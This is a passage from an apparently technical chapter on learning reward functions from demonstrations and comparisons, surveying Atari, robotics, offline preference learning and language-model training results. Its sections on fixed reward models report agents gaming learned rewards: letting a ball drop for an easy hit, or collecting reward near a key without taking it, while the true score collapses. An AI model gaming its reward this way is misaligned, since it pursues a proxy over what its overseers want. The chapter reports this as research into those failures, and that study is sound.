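DemPref could learn from a few dozen answers because its reward was simple. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) also combined demonstrations and comparisons, but it used a neural network as the reward model.

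### Unlimited comparisons and limited budgets

Although demonstrations provide a lot of information, comparisons can determine more of the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations in the same environment. The proof assumes that people never make mistakes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

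Under these assumptions, a demonstration shows that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as every other trajectory from the same starting state. Comparisons can establish this one pair at a time, so any reward that fits all the comparisons also fits the demonstrations. Comparisons can also rank two trajectories that are both worse than the best one, and a perfect demonstrator's choices would not reveal that ranking.

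In the rug example, a person who never makes mistakes takes the 10-step detour whether w is 3 or 10. The 18-step route and the 8-step route over the rug are both worse than the detour under either value, but a single comparison between them distinguishes the two values. The proof needs at least one comparison like this, whose answer doesn't already follow from the demonstrations. Comparisons would add nothing in an environment where the demonstrations already implied every ranking.

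Even with this result, a single demonstration can narrow down the possible rewards more than a single comparison. The same paper measured how much of the space of possible rewards remained after equal numbers of each, from 1 to 20, in a small grid world with two features. Demonstrations left less ambiguity at every number tested. One demonstration ruled out most of the possible rewards, while comparisons came close only at 15 or more. The paper describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the number of each grows, but its measurements show them only narrowing the gap.

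The comparisons in this test were random, so they were less efficient than DemPref's questions would be. In another of the paper's tests, a simulated agent had to avoid lava. Random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, so most of those comparisons gave little information about the most important part of the reward. Either kind of data alone was enough for almost perfect behaviour in new layouts when a teacher who already knew the reward chose both the environments and the examples, but a robot that is still learning the reward can't choose its questions that well.

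Demonstrations and comparisons can also take different amounts of effort per label. At the pace of the contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues, 20 comparisons would take 60 to 100 seconds. If a demonstration takes 10 seconds with a game controller, it is probably the faster way to narrow down the reward. If it takes several minutes with an awkward robot arm, a person could make dozens of comparisons in the same time, provided the robot can produce clips worth comparing.

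## What do experiments combining demonstrations and comparisons show?

DemPref learned a few weights for features its designers had chosen. In harder tasks, the reward model is a neural network that works from images, and the agent has to find good behaviour before anyone can prefer it. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tested whether demonstrations help with both problems.

### Nine Atari games

Atari games have a score, which gives an objective measure of success. Ibarz and colleagues hid it from the agent and used it only to evaluate the agent and to simulate a judge. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. Training then went as follows:

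1. The agent clones the demonstrations.
2. It plays the game, and a judge compares 500 pairs of clips from this early play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. The reward model learns from the answers.
4. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
5. The agent practises for 50 million steps. The judge compares another 6,300 pairs along the way, and the reward model keeps learning.

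During practice, an extra term in the training loss pushes the Q-value of each demonstrated action above those of the alternatives. The demonstrations therefore influence the agent throughout, not only at the start.

Ibarz and colleagues compared four setups: imitation alone, comparisons alone, demonstrations with comparisons, and a version that added automatic labels. A program usually judged the clips by the true game score, though contractors replaced it in some experiments. The automatic labels came from pairing each clip of early play with a random clip from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better, which added 1,000 labels without any extra judging.

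The table gives approximate average scores with the simulated judge and all 6,800 labels. The last column includes automatic labels.

| Game | Human demonstrator | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
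| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |

Demonstrations were decisive in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare. An agent trained without them seldom scores, so most pairs of clips give the judge no reason to prefer either one. Demonstrations bring the agent to parts of the game where the judge's comparisons are informative. Even so, the agent scored less than a tenth as much as the demonstrator in Montezuma's Revenge. The same learning algorithm reached only 4,640 points when trained on the true score, so the reward model accounts for little of that gap.

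Comparisons improved on imitation in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 labels. In Pong, the demonstrator lost by 8 points on average and the agent won by 19, which it could not have done by copying. In Private Eye, however, comparisons without automatic labels made the agent much worse than plain imitation.

In Enduro, a driving game, the demonstrations hurt the agent's performance. The agent could easily outdrive the demonstrator, but the extra loss term kept pulling it towards the demonstrator's actions. Fading the term out during practice raised the Enduro score but lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Breakout, a good player tunnels through the wall of bricks so the ball bounces around behind it. The demonstrator never did this, and automatic labels that favoured the demonstrations reduced the agent's score.

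### Human time and human judges

At the study's rate of 750 labels an hour, labelling 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours. The demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. After they rescaled each game's scores, the lowest score with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons was higher than the median score with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

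These estimates come mostly from the simulated judge. The contractors' labels gave similar results in most games and better ones in Beamrider, but clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. This was partly because the contractors carelessly mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the simulated judge made errors at similar rates, results barely changed in most games but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

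The contractors also rewarded things other than the score. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the player hit the ball, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, and the agent learned to repeat those movements without making progress. People who judge clips of under two seconds may well try to encourage steps towards the goal, but this encouragement lacks the potential-based form that makes reward shaping safe.

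### Exploiting a fixed reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed.

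One cause was timing, as the learned rewards matched the game's rewards well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25. For instance, if a reward model gives a reward just before the character picks up a key, an agent could collect the reward repeatedly without ever touching the key. Because the simulated judge answered consistently, its answers also showed which rewards were larger but little about how much larger.

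When the judge kept answering during training, such exploits showed up in new clips and the judge's answers corrected them. Scores sometimes dropped for a while before the correction, especially when labels were noisy. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was fixed.

A fixed reward model can fail even if it predicts people's answers almost perfectly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models that had very low error on unseen comparisons but produced poor policies. Irrelevant features, errors in the answers and missing information about the state could all make the problem worse.

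A reward model can make the same kind of mistake as in the brake light example. Suppose the cup robot leans forward whenever it puts a cup down. In every pair of clips, the one people prefer shows both delivery and leaning, so a reward for leaning predicts their answers as well as a reward for delivering. A policy trained on the leaning reward can earn it by leaning forward without a cup. A clip of this new policy would reveal the mistake, but more clips of the old behaviour would not.

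### Learning from ranked demonstrations

People can compare demonstrations instead of the agent's own behaviour. T-REX, the method from Brown, Goo and colleagues that often doubled the best demonstration's performance, starts with imperfect demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It pairs clips from different demonstrations and labels the clip from the higher-ranked one as better. It then trains a reward model on these labels and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well under that model. Ten ranked demonstrations supply 45 ordered pairs, and each pair can yield many pairs of clips.

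Suppose three recorded deliveries took 40, 30 and 20 steps, and someone ranked the quickest one best. A reward that subtracts 1 for every step fits the ranking, and a robot trained on it may find a 12-step route that nobody demonstrated. But a reward that is highest at exactly 20 steps also fits the ranking. Whether the robot surpasses its demonstrators depends on which of these rewards the network learns.

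In simulated locomotion, T-REX did significantly better than its demonstrations in every test with two of the three bodies, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Brown, Goo and colleagues compared it with GAIL, which used the demonstrators' actions as well as their states, and with a form of cloning that used only the states, as T-REX did.

A short calculation shows when a learned reward is good enough to beat the demonstrator. Suppose it is within ε of the true reward at every step. It can then overrate one policy by at most ε/(1 − γ) and underrate another by the same amount. The policy that looks best under the learned reward is therefore at most

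2ε / (1 − γ)

below the true best. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this is 10. The policy is certain to beat any demonstrator who scores more than 10 below the best possible return, but might not beat a better one. The limit on ε has to hold wherever the policy goes, including states that no demonstration reached. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises T-REX on this point, since it optimises a fixed reward and the agent may meet states missing from the demonstrations.

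T-REX also needs someone to rank the demonstrations. D-REX, from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, produces the ranking itself. It trains a policy by cloning the demonstrations, runs it with increasing amounts of noise, and ranks the noisier runs lower. This works if more noise means worse performance, but *Imitating the Imperfect* questions whether that holds for complex tasks. The cloned Mario controller that got stuck against obstacles is a likely counterexample, because a few random jumps might have freed it, in which case D-REX would rank the better runs lower.

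### Six kinds of feedback

If combining two kinds of data helps, adding more kinds might help further. Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons of descriptions. A correction improves on a given clip. A description gives a score to a group of similar states and actions. They trained each reward model on about 10,000 items of one kind.

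Several kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Descriptions generally performed best and were the most robust to noise, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. However, each simulated description contained the average true reward for its group of states, a figure that a person could hardly supply. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

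They then combined all six by averaging the reward models' predictions, either equally or with more weight on models with less uncertain predictions. For HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single kind. For Walker2d, a two-legged body, it did no better than the average single kind. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a selected few would work better than combining all six.

Their results also suggest that it is hard to judge a reward model without training a policy on it. Rewards that correlated less well with the true reward still produced nearly expert behaviour in the Humanoid task, while rewards that correlated well produced poor behaviour in the Ant task.

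### LEOPARD

In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) train one reward model on all the feedback at once, instead of averaging separately trained models. Their method, LEOPARD, turns all feedback into statements that some trajectories are better than others. It ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent does, and everything the agent does above *negative demonstrations*, which show what to avoid. People can also rank the demonstrations within each group.

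For each trajectory τ, the model calculates the probability of choosing it over all the trajectories ranked below it:

P(τ) = exp(β·R(τ)) / [ exp(β·R(τ)) + Σ exp(β·R(τ′)) ],

where R is the return and the sum runs over the lower-ranked trajectories τ′. Suppose the current reward model gives a good demonstration a return of 3, two of the agent's attempts 1 and 0, and a negative demonstration −1. With β = 1, the probabilities are 83% for the good demonstration and 88% and 73% for the two attempts. Training raises these probabilities. The formula uses only recorded trajectories, so the learner doesn't need to know everything else the person could have done. But ranking good demonstrations above all of the agent's behaviour becomes a mistake once the agent outperforms them, as it did in Enduro.

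With four demonstrations and 256 comparisons, LEOPARD reached an average score of 5,650 on HalfCheetah. The usual sequence of inverse reinforcement learning followed by comparisons reached 1,540 at its best setting. LEOPARD also outperformed the alternatives on the other three tasks, though it used rankings of the demonstrations, which the alternatives could not use.

Brown, Ek and Mullins then varied the mixture of feedback, using less of one kind when they added more of another. The table shows average final scores, and higher is better.

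| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and negative demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

The full mixture was not the best on any task. Comparisons combined with good demonstrations came first or second on three of the four tasks, but good demonstrations alone came first on two. Some gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. On HalfCheetah, for example, the lead is 630 points, with standard errors of 386 and 555. The Cliff Walking averages leave out up to 3 of 16 runs per mixture because those runs scored extremely low.

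Negative demonstrations clearly helped only in Cliff Walking, where falling off the cliff is an obvious mistake. They replaced good demonstrations, so the lower scores elsewhere could come from having fewer good examples.

### MAVRL

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, also learn a single reward, but give each kind of feedback its own behavioural model. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Demonstrators choose actions in proportion to exp(βQ). A rating shows which of several intervals the return probably falls in. A *stop*, when a supervisor interrupts the robot, becomes more likely as mistakes accumulate. If the robot is still running at step t,

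P(stop at step t) = 1 − exp( −λ Σₖ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ Δₖ ),

where the sum runs over the steps so far, Δₖ is how much worse the action at step k was than the best one, λ is the supervisor's strictness, and ρ makes older mistakes count for less. Suppose λ = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and the robot makes two mistakes in a row that each cost 1. The supervisor stops it with probability 39% after the first and, if it is still running, 53% after the second.

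MAVRL adds up the log-probabilities of all the feedback, so nobody has to choose a weight for each kind, though the weights still depend on assumptions such as β. One network outputs an average reward and an uncertainty for each state and action, and another learns the Q-values that demonstrations and stops require. MAVRL beat averaging separate reward models in all four environments where Baur and colleagues compared them. In a lunar-landing task, MAVRL scored 93.5 and averaging scored 59.9, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100.

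In the main tests, the learner using all four kinds of feedback came first or close to first in four of six environments, but it also had more data. In the three grid worlds, it received 385 items of feedback, while a learner with comparisons alone received 64. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every grid-world learner had a budget of 64 items.

| Feedback in the grid worlds | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
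|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds, 385 items | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| All four kinds, budget of 64 | 62 | 53 | 46 |
| Comparisons, budget of 64 | 59 | 70 | 75 |
| Demonstrations, budget of 64 | 45 | 61 | 45 |
| Demonstrations and ratings, budget of 64 | 99 | 88 | 56 |

With equal budgets, combining all four kinds of feedback did clearly worse than comparisons alone in the trap world, and clearly worse than demonstrations with ratings in the cliff world. An automatic search chose how to divide the 64 items among the four kinds. It could have assigned almost all of them to the best pair, so part of the shortfall may be due to a poor search. In the lunar-landing task, demonstrations alone scored 116 and all four kinds together scored 112. The other two environments were too easy to reveal differences between the methods.

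These budgets also count each demonstration or comparison as one item, so the test does not show which mixture makes the best use of someone's time.

### When the sources conflict

Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when one source is much less reliable than the learner assumes. In the cliff and sparse worlds, a learner with all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable. Learners that used only the unreliable source kept 22% to 79%.

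Bad demonstrations did far more damage, cutting the combined learner's performance to 38% in the cliff world and 50% in the sparse world, about as low as when all four sources were bad. The learner assumed β = 10, while the simulated demonstrator acted almost at random, with β = 0.1. If the right action is worth 0.5 more than the wrong one, this demonstrator picks it 51% of the time, but a demonstrator with β = 10 would pick it 99% of the time. Under the learner's assumption, each wrong action therefore favours a reward with the opposite preference by about 148 to 1. Assuming a lower β would have limited the damage, but the learner would have learned less from good demonstrations.

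The errors in this test were random, and Metz and colleagues, LEOPARD and MAVRL all used only simulated feedback. Their simulated people may be careless, but they usually want exactly what the benchmark measures. The Atari contractors' random mistakes mattered little in most games, but their consistent preference for hitting the ball did more harm in Pong and Breakout. Simulations of this kind leave out such preferences. Demonstrations can also be consistently misleading, like those of the aggressive driver who wants a car that drives timidly, and collecting more of them would not correct the error.

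## How are comparisons used with offline data and learned skills?

In the Atari experiments, the agent had to keep playing to give people new clips to compare. A real robot may break things while producing such clips. *Offline preference-based learning* takes the clips from existing recordings, so the robot doesn't have to move while the system learns a reward and a policy.

### Asking about recorded clips

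Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) describe one such method, OPRL, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. It works as follows:

1. The system cuts the recordings into short clips, and a person compares a few random pairs.
2. It trains several reward models on the answers, each from a different random starting point.
3. It searches the remaining pairs for one whose answer would be especially useful, and the person compares that pair.
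4. It retrains the reward models and returns to step 3 until the person has answered enough questions.
5. The reward models score every step in the whole dataset, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy that does well on those scores.

The recordings can be of any quality, and they don't have to show the task that the person has in mind.

Shin and colleagues tried two ways to choose the pair in step 3. One is *disagreement*, which is p(1 − p) when a fraction p of the reward models rate the first clip higher. It is highest when the models split evenly. The other is information gain, as in DemPref. If one model gives the first clip a 51% chance of winning and another gives it 49%, disagreement is at its maximum of 0.25 even though both predictions are close to even, and the information gain is almost zero. If the two predictions are 95% and 5%, disagreement is still 0.25,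 but the information gain is 0.71 bits.

### When any reward will do

Before testing the method, Shin and colleagues checked whether the usual benchmarks could test it. They took 17 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and replaced the true rewards with zero or with the dataset's average reward at every step. Neither replacement gives any information about which actions are good. The table shows four of the results with advantage-weighted regression.

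| Task and data | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed practice data | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Medium maze, trips to random goals | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

In the first two rows, the learner did about as well without the reward as with it. The formula for advantage-weighted cloning, which weights each recorded action by exp(A/λ), shows why. With a reward of zero everywhere, every advantage A is zero and every weight is 1, so the method becomes plain behavioural cloning, which works well if the recordings are good. A constant reward can also guide the learner. For example, when an episode ends as soon as the robot falls, a reward of 1 per step gives longer episodes a higher return, so the learner favours staying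 upright.

Other offline algorithms can succeed even when the reward is wrong. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li and colleagues, 2023), discussed in *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), reports good performance with zero, random and even negated rewards. Caution about unrecorded actions can produce this effect. Suppose every recorded trip goes around the rug and delivers the cup, and we give the learner the opposite of the true reward: −10 for a delivery and +1 for each step on the rug. A cautious learner might value any unrecorded action at −100. Following the recorded route is worth −10, so the robot still delivers the cup. The reward affects the robot's behaviour only where the recordings contain alternatives. If we add recordings of trips that take two steps across the rug and then deliver the cup, those trips are worth −8, and the robot switches to crossing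 the rug.

This makes many claims to have learned a reward hard to assess. On one HalfCheetah dataset of mixed practice, OPRL scored between 94 and 100 with every method of choosing questions, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training with the true reward scores 100. But replacing every reward with the average also scores about 95. To show that a reward model has learned something, researchers need to show that it does clearly better than an uninformative reward when both are used with the same offline algorithm. Even then, the test covers only choices that appear in the data. An agent that practises with the learned reward could still find and exploit errors that the offline algorithm's caution had hidden.

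Shin and colleagues kept the five tasks on which the uninformative alternatives did noticeably worse: two mazes, a traffic simulation, HalfCheetah with random data, and one kitchen task. The last two barely met this criterion. Choosing questions by disagreement between reward models beat choosing them at random on four of the five tasks, though each result is an average of only three runs. In the smaller maze, 10 to 15 comparisons were enough to come close to the result with the true reward. HalfCheetah, whose state has 17 numbers instead of the maze's four, needed about 200.

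A program that knew the true reward answered these questions. In a small study, six people answered instead, and the best version scored 122.6 in the medium maze, compared with 134.6 using the true reward. When the average reward was used everywhere, the score there was only 31, so the people's answers clearly helped.

Learners also used comparisons to learn behaviours that no recording showed in full. In one test, the dataset contained only trips between random points in an open room. From comparisons of short clips, the learner learned to circle the room counter-clockwise by joining pieces of different trips. Another test used 1,000 recordings of random movements with a cart and pole. The pole was balanced for 23 of 200 steps on average in the recordings and for 111 under the learned policy.

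### Choosing which skills to learn

Random movements in the recordings are more of a problem when a robot learns skills from them, because the skill model copies those movements too. Skill Preferences, the method from Wang, Lee and colleagues, uses feedback first to choose which recordings to learn skills from, and then to teach the robot a task with those skills.

The recordings were 601 expert trajectories and 601 random-policy trajectories from the simulated kitchen. A simulated human labelled 120 of them as structured or noisy. These are yes-or-no labels rather than comparisons. A classifier trained on the labels estimated the probability that a person would want a given trajectory, and the skill model's training loss on each trajectory was multiplied by this probability. If the classifier gives every expert trajectory 0.95 and every random one 0.05, the expert trajectories' share of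 the total weight rises from half to 95%.

In the second stage, the robot practises in the kitchen, choosing one ten-action skill at a time. The simulated human compares clips of five skills (50 actions) each and picks the one that made more progress towards finishing the task. The reward model learns to score the choice of a skill in a given state.

Wang and colleagues tested this on six tasks that required one to three manipulations, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle. Most took 300 to 1,000 comparisons. On five of the six, the robot eventually matched an oracle, which was SPiRL with clean expert recordings and the true reward. Tripling the number of comparisons made little difference. A robot that learned from comparisons of single actions did worse, even though it had first cloned the clean recordings.

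Without the 120 labels, the robot learned its skills from all the recordings equally and solved none of the six tasks, even though it received the same kind of comparisons during practice. A comparison can only show which of two clips is better, which is little help if the skills rarely produce anything useful in either. This failure may be specific to the kitchen, since skills learned from half-random data were still somewhat useful in Pertsch and colleagues' block-stacking test.

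Wang and colleagues also tried replacing comparisons with questions about whether each skill had completed part of the task. With the same number of questions, comparisons worked better on five of the six tasks. A robot that has moved its gripper most of the way to the kettle hasn't completed any part of the task, but it can still be preferred in a comparison.

The problem solved with the 120 labels was unusually easy. A robot arm moving at random looks nothing like an expert opening a microwave, so a classifier needs few examples to tell them apart, and an automatic test for jerky movement might have worked as well. Real logs contain behaviour that is smooth and purposeful but unwanted, such as carrying a cup over the rug. People may also disagree about which behaviour is worth learning, whereas the simulated human applied one rule throughout.

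### Searching a smaller set of behaviours

Both methods reduce the number of behaviours that the comparisons must distinguish. In the earlier example of a robot fetching a cup, there were 4²⁰⁰ possible sequences of single actions and 50²⁰ sequences of skills. Identifying one sequence would take at least 400 ideal yes-or-no answers in the first case and 113 in the second. Several newer methods reduce the number of behaviours further.

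One of them comes from Yang, Hsu and colleagues, who use comparisons to choose the code z that selects a policy in a forward-backward representation. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the entries of B, the learned description of each state, so that r = B · ψ for some list of weights ψ. The formula for the code then becomes

z = E[ B r ] = E[ B Bᵀ ] ψ.

Training keeps the matrix E[B Bᵀ] close to the identity, so z is approximately equal to ψ. The Bradley-Terry formula can then use z directly:

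P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −z · (B̄₁ − B̄₂) ) ),

where B̄₁ and B̄₂ are the averages of B over the two clips. In effect, z plays the same role as the feature weights in DemPref, except that the features come from the data and not from a designer. It has at most a few hundred entries, and as long as B is fixed, the search for it is a convex problem, meaning that it has no poor local solutions to get stuck in.

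With 2,000 comparisons, this search achieved an average return of 533 across four tasks for a simulated two-legged walker. The best of five other offline methods reached 254. Also fitting F and B to the comparisons raised the average to 763 but made the problem non-convex. In a separate test with a four-legged robot, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%.

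A script with access to the true returns made most of these comparisons. Yang and colleagues also used three robot-hand and robot-arm datasets with human labels. Their method did clearly better than the alternatives on one, slightly worse than the best alternative on another, and practically the same as the best alternative on the third.

### Asking about values instead of rewards

A question can reduce uncertainty about the reward without helping the robot choose what to do. Two reward models might disagree about a patch of rug behind the sofa, for example, where no sensible route goes. OPRIDE therefore looks for disagreement about value. It trains a value function V for each reward model by offline reinforcement learning, then picks the two trajectories that maximise

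| ( V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁) ) − ( V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂) ) |,

where V₁ and V₂ come from two different reward models. Suppose V₁ gives the trajectories 10 and 8, and V₂ gives them 5 and 3. Both favour the first trajectory by 2, so the expression is |5 − 5| = 0 and the question is not worth asking. If V₂ instead gives them 5 and 9, the models favour different trajectories and the expression is |5 − (−1)| = 6.

To limit the effect of errors in the learned reward, the method also lowers the discount factor γ where the value estimates vary most. Discount factors between 0.7 and 0.8 worked well. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its weight with γ = 0.99 but less than 6% with γ = 0.75, so errors in distant rewards have less effect.

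Yang, Hu and colleagues gave each method ten comparisons per task. OPRIDE averaged 65.3 across ten simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 57.0 for the next best method and 30.4 for OPRL. They also ran the check that is needed in light of the work on wrong rewards. The table combines two of their experiments.

| Task | Zero reward | Negated true reward | OPRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
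| Soccer | 33.3 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Push past a wall | 81.9 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

OPRIDE's comparisons were clearly useful in the last two tasks. In the first two, it barely beat a zero or negated reward, so those scores are little evidence that it learned the right reward. OPRL did much worse than a zero reward on three of the four tasks, which suggests that a reward model trained on ten answers can be worse than no reward. The reward mattered more here than in Li and colleagues' experiments, probably because of the data. Yang, Hu and colleagues report that slightly altered recordings of a scripted solution made up all of the earlier dataset but only 5% of theirs.

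The results also qualify the earlier finding in favour of disagreement between reward models. When Yang and colleagues changed only how OPRIDE chose questions, the sweeping score was 28.7 with random questions, 18.2 with ordinary disagreement and 78.5 with disagreement about value. Disagreement between reward models may not be very informative when they have learned from only a few answers. Shin and colleagues suspected the same when disagreement brought less benefit on HalfCheetah with 25 starting comparisons than with 50.

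### Practising close to the demonstrations

Recordings can also limit what a robot tries when it is allowed to practise. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, clone an expert's demonstrations and then consider only policies that behave similarly to the clone. Their method, BRIDGE, measures similarity with the *Hellinger distance* between the trajectories that two policies produce. In one common form, this is

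H(p, q) = √( 1 − Σ √( p(τ) q(τ) ) ),

which is 0 for identical behaviour and 1 for policies that never produce the same trajectory. If the clone takes the detour 80% of the time and crosses the rug otherwise, a policy that takes each route half the time is at a distance of 0.23. A policy that never leaves the counter is at a distance of 1. With a limit of 0.4, the robot could try the first but not the second.

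The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve it. Within the limit, the robot repeatedly picks two policies whose comparison would be most informative, runs both, and a person chooses the better result. Macuglia and colleagues prove a bound on the *regret*, the total amount by which the policies tried over T rounds fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the bound is

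√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √( T / (n · γ_min) ),

where γ_min is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any state and action that they visit at all. For 100 rounds, the first term falls from 15.5 with 10 demonstrations to 3.1 with 1,000. In two small discrete problems and two simulated robot tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than either cloning or comparisons alone.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. Suppose instead that the best policy always takes the detour, while the demonstrators cross the rug a fifth of the time. The distance between the best policy and an accurate clone is then 0.32. A limit of 0.4 includes the best policy, but more demonstrations eventually reduce the limit below 0.32, and after that no comparison can lead the robot to it. Macuglia and colleagues likewise warn that too small a limit can exclude the best policy. If the demonstrators are optimal,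 enough demonstrations make comparisons unnecessary, because the clone already performs as well as possible. Comparisons are therefore most useful when the demonstrations are few or slightly flawed and the limit is large.

### Reusing answers from other tasks

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, try to avoid asking people about the new task. People compared 100 pairs of recordings for each of a few earlier tasks, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. From these answers, the method learns a reward model and a code for the difference between two trajectories. As the robot practises a new task, the system matches each new pair of trajectories with earlier pairs that have a similar place among the codes, then labels the new pair by a weighted vote of the earlier answers. If 70% of the matching weight belongs to pairs in which people preferred the first trajectory, the system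 records the first as better, with a confidence of 0.7. It lowers the confidence if the new pair looks unlike anything in the earlier data.

PrefO2O gives the robot a first guess at the reward and a supply of automatic answers, which narrows the search less directly than the other methods do. In simulation, it matched or beat a method that received correct comparisons for the new task. When the earlier answers were about a different robot, its performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points, a much smaller drop than for the other transfer methods.

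Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that people's preferences share a structure across related tasks, such as a liking for direct movements and a stable grip. This is plausible for how a robot should move, but less so for what it should achieve. If a window is half open, the method cannot determine whether its owner wants it opened or closed, because nobody answers a question about the window. Its success probably depends on earlier tasks that happen to suggest the right goal, and when there was only one earlier task, the results did vary with the choice of task.

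### Behaviour that nobody recorded

People can only compare behaviour that was recorded. If every recorded trip crosses the rug, they can say which crossing is better but can't ask for a detour. The offline learner may still find a detour if the recordings contain all its parts, as it did when it circled the room. If nobody ever drove the robot along the far wall, the learner has no parts to join there, and a cautious algorithm will keep the robot away even if the reward model gives that route a high score.

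In one of Yang, Hsu and colleagues' tests, a point had to travel to one of four corners of a room. With 2,000 comparisons, their method averaged returns of 927, 753 and 598 for three corners and 6 for the fourth, which the point rarely visited in the recordings. Better answers to the comparisons would not have solved the problem, since five methods that received the true reward in a related test averaged at most 236 for that corner.

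Theoretical results also suggest that comparisons don't remove the need for coverage. Ren and Xie prove that their guarantee for learning from one score per trajectory extends to comparisons of whole trajectories, with the same dependence on how well the data cover the best policy. For a given shortfall in return, the number of trajectories the guarantee requires grows with the fourth power of the task's length, so a task twice as long needs 16 times as many.

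Letting the robot practise can fill the gaps in the recordings, but it brings back the risk that offline learning was meant to avoid. Yang, Hsu and colleagues explained the failure at the fourth corner with a map of the places the recordings covered. A designer could at least look for gaps by drawing such a map before asking anyone to compare clips.

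## How do demonstrations and comparisons divide the work in language models?

A language model can practise without breaking anything. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, its action is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics add that token to the end. Nobody has to learn these dynamics or reset a scene between attempts. The model can produce more responses than people have time to compare, so human effort is the scarce resource. Developers use demonstrations and comparisons at different stages of training.

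### Four stages of training

The probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities:

π(y | x) = Πⱼ π(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

| Stage | Data | Counterpart in robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Existing text, mostly from the web | Cloning unlabelled logs |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with example responses | Cloning demonstrations |
| Reward modelling | Pairs of responses with a verdict | Preference-based reward learning |
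| Reinforcement learning | Prompts alone | Practice under the learned reward |

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the first two stages minimise the same loss and differ only in the data. Meta pre-trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a behavioural prior, which gives high probability to whatever people tend to write. People on a web forum may respond to a question with an answer, an insult or another question, and a pre-trained model can continue in any of these ways. SFT makes helpful answers much more likely. The model then produces responses worth comparing, much as demonstrations brought the Atari agents to the parts of a game where a judge could form a preference.

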